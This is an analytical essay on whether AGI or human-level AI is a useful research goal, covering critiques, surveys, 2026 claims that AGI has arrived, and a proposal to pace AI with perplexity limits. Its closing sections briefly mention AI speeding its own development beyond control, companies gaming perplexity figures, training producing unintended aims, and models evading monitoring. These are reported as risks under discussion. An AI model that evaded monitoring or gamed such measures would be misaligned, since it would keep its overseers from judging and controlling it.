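A goal lottery happens when money or luck leads researchers to adopt a goal they can't otherwise justify. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the pursuit of record benchmark scores, which brings fame and funding even when the scores are a poor guide to real use. They also cite the decades when most of the field neglected deep learning while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules.

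People build up generality debt when they put off hard decisions because they assume a general system will handle them. Salvaggio mentions experts who accept rising energy use today in the hope that AGI will work out how to stop climate change.

The last trap is normalised exclusion, in which the people setting the goals leave out others who have a stake in them or useful knowledge. Trade unions, for example, have had little say about AGI, although most of its supporters expect it to transform work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a definition few people outside the two companies would have chosen.

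To see which traps belong to the goal, we can imagine two changes. In one, everybody agrees on a precise definition of AGI. In the other, the field drops AGI but keeps its present funding and incentives. These are rough judgements about what would follow:

| Trap | With a precise definition | With no AGI goal |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Mostly gone | Gone for AGI, but likely to return with the next broad goal |
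| Bad science | Claims easier to test, incentives unchanged | Somewhat better |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Better only if the definition states its values | Narrower goals still involve values |
| Goal lottery | Possibly worse, with a clearer score to chase | Commercial pressure remains |
| Generality debt | Somewhat better | Much better |
| Normalised exclusion | Little change | Computing power stays with a few companies |

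The illusion of consensus and generality debt depend most on the goal. The goal lottery comes mainly from incentives, and the expert-systems example may even support McCarthy's argument. Companies backed expert systems because the systems looked likely to pay off soon, and McCarthy distrusted that sort of reason.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes the traps worse, so showing that the traps exist elsewhere doesn't refute them. But they support this claim mostly with examples, which make it hard to tell how much worse. Somebody could match papers with AGI as their stated motivation to similar papers without it, and compare how often other teams can repeat the results. If the AGI papers did no worse, the charge of bad science would be much weaker.

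### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should describe their goals in highly specific language. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, perhaps by sharing computing power more evenly among them. More people should help choose the goals, including users, the people who label training data, and experts from other disciplines.

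Setting specific goals is compatible with McCarthy's advice not to waste time on definitions, because he allowed for precision within a limited setting. In a particular grocery, he wrote, a lemon can simply be any small yellow fruit. Similarly, a team can leave "human-level AI" approximate and still state exactly what its next memory experiment has to achieve. The second recommendation would conflict with the target only if everyone had to pursue it, and McCarthy meant his standard only for basic research.

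Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider keeping AGI as a goal but defining it better. They discuss a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who separated disagreements about goals from those about predictions and risks, and suggested levels of AGI like those used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree that this may avoid some of the traps, and they admit that they can't rule out a good version of the goal.

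They still give three reasons for dropping AGI as a goal. People often want AGI because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. "Intelligence" and "generality" also carry so much cultural baggage that even a careful definition may feed hype. Finally, they think people who pursue AGI lose sight of whether technology helps anyone. If the field must have one goal, they would prefer that it be to support and benefit people.

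The first reason is a convincing argument against making human-level AI the north-star goal, but not against making it one target among several. The second is partly about the term "AGI". A researcher who says "this system can now learn a new job from a week of instruction" gives a journalist less to exaggerate than one who announces a step towards AGI, even if both have the same goal.

The third reason brings back the problem they started with, because "benefit" is at least as contested as "AGI". A drug company, a trade union and a privacy campaigner could all support it and still want very different research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hope inclusive, democratic deliberation would deal with these disagreements. That might work, but people could also deliberate about what they want from human-level AI. The goal of benefiting people is also less useful than the goal of human-level AI to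 a scientist choosing between two theories of memory.

### What do AI researchers want?

Salvaggio supports his case with a survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About 20 per cent of the 475 respondents were students. Universities were the main employer or affiliation for 67 per cent and corporate research for 19 per cent. Just over half were in North America.

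*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the result and quotes the original wording. When respondents had to choose, 77 per cent gave priority to designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23 per cent to "the direct pursuit of AGI".

Far fewer than 475 people may have answered the questions behind these percentages. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31 per cent chose robots and other AI with a body, while just over 55 per cent chose reasoning. If 150 people had answered the AGI question, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, which would still leave a large majority. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people who choose to answer questions about AGI may have unusual views on it.

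The choice is also rather odd, because someone could want to pursue AGI and insist on acceptable risks along the way, but respondents had to pick one. Salvaggio takes the result as a sign that most of these experts would agree with him that AGI distracts from better goals. It is at least as likely that they put safety first. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that most respondents did not support halting AGI research. Nobody asked them whether thinking about human-level AI helps in choosing a project.

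In the same survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging methods, and they did so before the large gains of 2026. Their view is compatible with McCarthy's, since he too thought that new ideas were needed.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 usable responses, and asked respondents what worried them most about AI. About 5 per cent of the answers mentioned hype, compared with about 11 per cent for malicious use, the most common worry. This suggests that few AI researchers see hype as the field's main problem. It doesn't show that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wrong about hype, because people could be concerned about it without putting it first.

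### Are people general?

The opposite complaint is that human-level AI is too narrow a goal. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists. We find walking easy and chess hard because our ancestors' survival depended on walking. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary programmer can now write a program that beats him. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good at it only by human standards.

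They require a goal for the field to be feasible, consistent and assessable. A feasible goal is one somebody could reach, at least in theory. A consistent goal really is general if it is described as general, and an assessable goal has clear subgoals and a metric. They judge that Legg and Hutter's goal is not feasible, that the one in OpenAI's charter is not assessable, and that Hendrycks and colleagues' is not consistent.

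Their case on feasibility relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is roughly that no optimisation method beats any other when we average over every possible problem. A similar result holds for learning. Suppose a program has studied some examples and must predict the answers to three new yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible sets of answers. If the examples leave all eight equally likely, the program will get 1.5 answers right on average, whatever method it uses.

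In the real world, however, new cases tend to resemble old ones, so a program that expects this will beat one that guesses. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best at everything conceivable, but not one that is very good at everything people do. Nor is it a clear objection to Legg and Hutter, because their measure gives simpler environments more weight, whereas the theorem treats all problems alike.

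Goldfeder and colleagues also make the point in terms of energy. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each one shrinks towards zero. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Learning to read helps with law, medicine and cooking, and a system only has to learn it once. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that related tasks can help each other, but point out that unrelated ones can interfere with each other. The training experiments described earlier found examples of both.

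Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a protein specialist, unless it had specialised parts inside. But an AI with separate parts for proteins and laundry could still do both, and the definition of human-level AI doesn't require it to use the same part for each.

AlphaFold does show a drawback of a human-level target. People can't work out most protein shapes by looking at the sequence, so a target built from human abilities gives researchers little reason to work on predicting them. McCarthy could call this work applied science and leave it to others. But if everyone in AI had followed his standard, the field might have missed one of its most useful results.

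Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already disputed LeCun's view of people in a post in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's standard, covers every computable environment. General intelligence is the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis thinks brains have this ability, and called them "in fact extremely general".

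Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Some arithmetic supports them. If a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits, it can't hold a table with an arbitrary answer for every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs, which has 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Yet nearly all such tables are noise that nobody would want to learn, and a computer with the same storage couldn't hold one either.

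The two sides agree on most of the facts. People can learn an enormous range of useful things, but only a minute fraction of everything conceivable. Whether to call that "general" is more a choice of definition than a question of fact. The choice also matters less for McCarthy's goal than for AGI, because the term "human-level AI" doesn't include the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the wording of a whole field's goal matters, because people who believe humans are general may settle for imitating them. They are right to raise the problem of imitation, but copying the human mind was only one of McCarthy's two routes to human-level AI, and he took the other.

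### Which tasks are important?

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They apply their three criteria much more strictly to other people's definitions than to their own.

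SAI avoids the No Free Lunch problem by leaving out useless tasks, so its feasibility depends on which tasks count as useful. Its proponents think it avoids the problem because it only has to learn tasks, not do them all from the start. But the No Free Lunch argument is about limits on learning, so that can't be the reason.

The definition is also more demanding than human-level AI, because it requires superhuman performance at every task people can do. Careful people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a system could improve on them only by playing faster. The paper's abstract avoids this problem by requiring superhuman performance only at important tasks that people can do, but the full definition applies a test of usefulness only to other tasks.

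SAI is more consistent, since Goldfeder and colleagues never call it general. Their praise of specialists is still in some tension with a definition that covers every human task. If one system has to adapt to every task, it is a general learner that can specialise. If SAI means a collection of specialists, something must choose or build the right one for each new task, and the speed of learning also depends on whatever does this.

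The third criterion causes the most trouble. Suppose one system learns contract law in 2 days and laundry in 20, while another learns law in 10 days and laundry in 4. The table shows their average learning times under two ways of weighting the tasks.

| Weights | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Law 80%, laundry 20% | 5.6 days | 8.8 days |
| Law 20%, laundry 80% | 16.4 days | 5.2 days |

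Which system is ahead depends on how the tasks are weighted. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined usefulness or said how to judge a task's importance. They mention economic value and social agreement as options and consider the choice largely separate from their argument, but a measure of progress depends on it. Using economic value would bring back much of OpenAI's definition, which they reject, and relying on social agreement would bring back the disputes over values that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe.

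Learning speed alone can also mislead, because a system with most of a skill built in will pick up the rest quickly. Chollet's measure therefore accounts for what a system knew at the start. Anyone who wants to show that a system exceeds humans will have to measure some humans, even though Goldfeder and colleagues object to using people as a yardstick.

They also expect SAI to lead to subgoals. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, and world models, which let it simulate what might happen before it acts. They are sceptical of models that produce text one piece at a time, because small errors can build up. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps are all correct is

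(1 − e)ⁿ

A model that makes errors in 1 per cent of steps and never corrects them would get 500 steps all right only about 0.7 per cent of the time. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the chance rises to about 61 per cent. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether errors pile up, and models that complete long proofs and programs must be correcting or avoiding many of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that SAI doesn't dictate a particular design, so someone could adopt their goal and keep working on language models.

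For many projects, it wouldn't matter which of the two goals a team chose. A model that stops learning after training falls short of both, so a team working on continual learning doesn't need to choose between them. The goals differ on problems like protein folding, where SAI has the advantage of including valuable work that people can't do.

The human-level target has a more practical advantage in that it crudely defines which tasks count. They are the tasks people do, and researchers can find them and measure how well people perform them. Nilsson could take his examples from an American job listing. No such listing exists for useful tasks that nobody can do yet, so Goldfeder and colleagues would have to write one before they could measure progress on that half of their goal.

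## Does the target still guide research now that AI matches people at many tasks?

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. "The Bay Area" is a clear direction from Los Angeles but a vague one from Los Gatos, a town on the region's southern edge. A driver can leave Los Angeles without deciding between San Francisco and San Jose, but a driver in Los Gatos has to choose.

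People now argue a lot about the definition of AGI, but by Irving's comparison, this doesn't show that the term never meant anything. If human-level AI was a useful goal from a distance and researchers have since come close to it, people should be arguing more about exactly where it is. But they might also argue more about a goal that never meant anything. In *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone compares AGI to the Second Coming, saying that if Christ floated down from heaven and gave a speech on Capitol Hill, many Christians would probably call him an impostor. On this view, both ideas were always too poorly specified for anyone to estimate their probability.

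Growing disagreement is weak evidence that the goal was useful and is now near, rather than always empty. Suppose someone thinks these two explanations equally likely. They expect disagreement to grow with 90 per cent probability if the first is true, and with 60 per cent probability if the second is true, because AI now attracts far more money and attention either way. Seeing disagreement grow should raise their confidence in the first explanation only from 50 to 60 per cent, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

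A better test would be to ask people with different definitions to rank Deep Blue, GPT-3 and a current model by how close they are to human-level AI. If nearly everyone gives the same ranking but they disagree about whether the current model has reached human level, the goal was fairly well defined while it was still far off. If they disagree just as much about the older systems, it probably wasn't. McDermott's 2007 complaint is some evidence against Irving's explanation, because he already thought the goal was badly defined when no machine was close to it.

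Time may provide another test of whether the goal was real. If it was, and AI keeps improving, people should eventually stop arguing about whether AI has reached it, just as nobody disputes that a driver in the middle of San Francisco is in the Bay Area. 虎嗅网 concludes from the continuing argument that AGI has not arrived. But it also lists four incompatible definitions: OpenAI's is about economic value, Chollet's about efficient learning, DeepMind's about a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic's about speeding up research. AI could meet one definition years before it meets all four, and people would keep arguing in the meantime, so the argument shows at most that AI has not yet met every definition.

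### Who says it has arrived?

The most careful claim came in February 2026, seven months before Astra. In a Nature comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The four authors, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics, had discussed the question for a year, according to Johnson at the University of California. They assumed that people have general intelligence and noted that its degree varies from person to person. *Are current large language models already AGI?* describes the levels of evidence they used. They thought language models had met the first two, passing a Turing test and performing at expert level.

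Chen and colleagues also criticised sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure just beyond it. This is a fair criticism of Dreyfus's later position, but some sceptics say in advance what would prove them wrong. ARC-AGI-3 came out the next month, and GPT-5.5 went on to score less than 1 per cent on it, which was good evidence for anyone who doubted that language models could quickly learn unfamiliar games. Astra removed most of that evidence in September, but the sceptics had been right about one ability for a few months.

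Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, raise another objection, that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective rather than mainly a property of individuals. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI with excellent exam results could replace a hospital or a research group. It is less of a problem for the goal of human-level AI, because such an AI would only have to match what individual people can do, including the work they do with others.

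One could also object to judging people and language models by their outputs alone, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text, whereas nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligence. That difference may matter a lot to someone who wants to know whether a model really thinks, but a researcher who wants to know what it still can't do has to look at its outputs anyway.

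The claims made after OpenAI released Astra on 3 September were much vaguer. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He told another interviewer that he personally thought "we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

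Huang had said almost the same thing in March, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* If he was right then, Astra cannot be the model that achieved it. He also has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's official account did not use the term AGI, and its launch posts listed benchmark results instead.

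Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's statement as a historical claim rather than a measurement. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without having everything that phones have today, and people may one day look back on Astra the same way. This is probably the most sensible reading, but it gives researchers nothing to work on, because a model can begin an era no matter what it still lacks.

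Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for the company's mission. 虎嗅网 reports that some of the contract's terms used to depend on AGI arriving, and that the two companies replaced this trigger with a fixed period. The vagueness of the term seems to have caused a practical problem here, as we would expect from McCarthy's view of approximate concepts.

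Some people who say AGI has arrived mean something quite modest by "AGI". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the business consultancy Forrester divides AGI into four stages and thinks the first has begun. At this stage, an AI works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. The expert panel that gave a median date of 2050 was forecasting something far more demanding. Forrester and the panel could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

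### Astra against the proposed tests

AGI Society tried to make the claims about Astra checkable by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It began by saying there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3, where it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn short, unfamiliar games efficiently. But Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, says the test measures only one part of intelligence. He expects there will never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

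For two of the oldest proposed tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the evidence comes from earlier GPT models and not from Astra. Astra is unlikely to do worse than its predecessors at conversation, so the missing Turing test matters little. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain through its design. It is harder to interpret, because the designers of a neural network can't fully explain even its ordinary outputs.

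Using tools, Astra scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Neither this score nor its uneven results on practical work show what fraction of human jobs it could do, as Nilsson's employment test would.

The society's list also includes Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot would have to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a test in which a robot would have to succeed as a student. The society says Astra has been evaluated in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which involves a body. There is therefore almost no evidence about whether Astra meets a definition of human-level AI that includes physical skills, though this gap doesn't matter if the definition leaves them out.

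Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Huang by pointing to ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. Marcus and Brundage had said beforehand that they would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the results. The choice of tasks and the threshold of eight are still matters of judgement.

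### Human level at what?

Definitions of AGI often combine how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, separates the two in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general, although they could barely write a good paragraph. He thinks AGI arrived with them, because predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that it makes other abilities possible.

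AI passed people at arithmetic decades ago but still has trouble running a shop. If it had improved evenly, it would have passed a child, then an average adult, then an expert, and "human level" would have marked a short stretch of that path. Instead, by the time an AI equals people at its weakest task, it may be far beyond them at everything else, so an AI that is about as good as a person at everything may never exist.

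Suppose we test a hypothetical AI system on five tasks, where 100 is the score of a typical person who does the task for a living. The system scores 300 in mathematics, 180 in programming, 70 in office work, 20 in learning on the job and 10 in housework. Its average score is 116, which seems to put it above human level, but its lowest score is far below human level. It reaches human level on two of the five tasks, or 40 per cent.

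The choice of measure also affects what researchers would do next. Project A would raise the score in mathematics from 300 to 500, project B in learning on the job from 20 to 100, and project C in housework from 10 to 20. The table includes a capped average, which counts any score above 100 as 100.

| | Average | Capped average | Minimum | Share at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 116 | 60 | 10 | 40% |
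| After project A | 156 | 60 | 10 | 40% |
| After project B | 132 | 76 | 10 | 60% |
| After project C | 118 | 62 | 20 | 40% |

Someone using the ordinary average would choose A, although the system is already three times as good as people at mathematics. Someone using the capped average or the share would choose B. Only someone using the minimum would choose C, which hardly improves the system but works on its weakest point.

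Real definitions use different measures too. Hendrycks and colleagues use something like the capped average, since mathematics can earn at most 10 points however skilled the system is. Marcus and Brundage use a share, with a threshold of 80 per cent. Anyone who insists that human-level AI must do everything people can do is using the minimum. The ordinary average is the worst of these measures for McCarthy's purpose, because it gives AI credit for improving further at tasks where it already outperforms people.

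The required reliability matters as well. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can work on its own for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only for about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. A programmer who can check the result and try again might accept a 50 per cent success rate, but an accountant filing a tax return would want much better than 80 per cent.

### What directs the work now?

Researchers can avoid most of this by aiming at a specific ability. Continual learning is the clearest case, because nearly everyone agrees that people do it and that current models do it badly. When Musser asked two pioneers of AGI what Astra and its rivals lacked, they also named specific abilities. Joscha Bach wants systems that learn well after reading far less than people do, whereas today's models have to read much of the Internet. Ben Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could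 do himself, and he thinks it lacks a creative spark.

Goertzel also calls the human level "an arbitrary point". But he and Bach found these gaps much as McCarthy did, by looking at people or imagining a better learner, and asking what machines could not do. Researchers can find subproblems this way without deciding when human-level AI has arrived. Of the two suggestions, learning from less data gives them a more concrete goal, because they can measure how much text a model was trained on but would first have to agree on how to recognise a creative spark.

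Others have tried to improve the test. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs any experience for an AI and a person, without revealing it beforehand. The proposal is meant to give developers a clear target while reducing hype. Because developers could not prepare for a fixed set of questions, the test would catch a system that had only learned a benchmark. But if a system's abilities were uneven, the result would depend heavily on the judge. A judge who set a week of mathematics and one who set a week of training on a new job could easily disagree about the same system.

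A second kind of target is automated AI research, in which AI does the work of improving AI. Companies treat this partly as a goal and partly as a danger, since AI that speeds up its own development could soon become hard to control. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew on private tests of AI research and on monitoring for signs that progress was speeding up. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses a "superhuman AI researcher" as its milestone. Such a system doesn't need physical skills such as washing dishes, so this target avoids many of the disputes about what counts as human level.

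The target still has to account for AI's uneven ability across tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) plans to track the share of model development work that AI does. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of that work ten times faster than people did, while people do the rest at the old speed. The work then takes 19 per cent of the original time (0.9 / 10 + 0.1), so research goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research could go only ten times faster. The share of work done by AI is therefore a poor guide to the speed of progress, and the remaining tenth may be the most valuable part to work on.

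The third kind of target is a number. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the goal of superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is supposed to be measured by the speed of learning. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested another number for a different purpose.

### Replacing a vague level with a number

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for AI companies to slow down together, which raised the question of how to measure their speed. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, answered for the company in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until people were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI.

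Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece of text that actually came next, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model always gives the right piece a probability of one in four, its log-perplexity is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random guess among four equally likely options.

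OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, which it tested on a set of its own program code. The first, GPT-3.5, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

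Unlike "human level", these figures don't require anyone to decide whether dishwashing counts, and a company can use them to compare its new model with its last one to several decimal places. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5 had already scored more than twice as much as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so anyone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress in between.

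Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Loss does not measure the second stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

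凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the figures behind Kaplan's objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

An estimate for other companies' models suggests that this pattern is not limited to OpenAI's. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, since companies facing a limit would put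 more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite. A smaller trick would be harder to notice. If a model gives a probability of one in a billion to one piece of text in every thousand, its log-perplexity rises by about 20.7 / 1,000, or 0.02, which would hide almost a year of progress at the rate before 2026.

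Honestly reported figures can also mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, a model choosing between two words might always give the right word a probability of 0.51. It would be right every time, with a perplexity of 1.96. A second model might give the right word 0.99 in four cases out of five and 0.30 in the fifth. It would be right only 80 per cent of the time, but its perplexity would be about 1.28, because the high probabilities in the first four cases lower its perplexity more than the mistake in the fifth raises it.

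Kaplan's third worry is that companies would respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. A binding limit would probably create this pressure, but using perplexity only to choose research projects would not.

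Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki had already acknowledged, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the failure to count progress after pretraining. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, as long as a reasonable outsider enforced it and people could improve the rules over time. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that.

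Perplexity has a more basic problem as a guide to research. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value. If perplexity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a researcher can't tell from that whether the model can now remember last week's work, or what to try if it can't. "Human level" is much vaguer, but researchers who compare the model with people can at least see that the memory is missing.

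Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He already needed a score for overall ability to show what perplexity leaves out, and somebody had to choose its tests.
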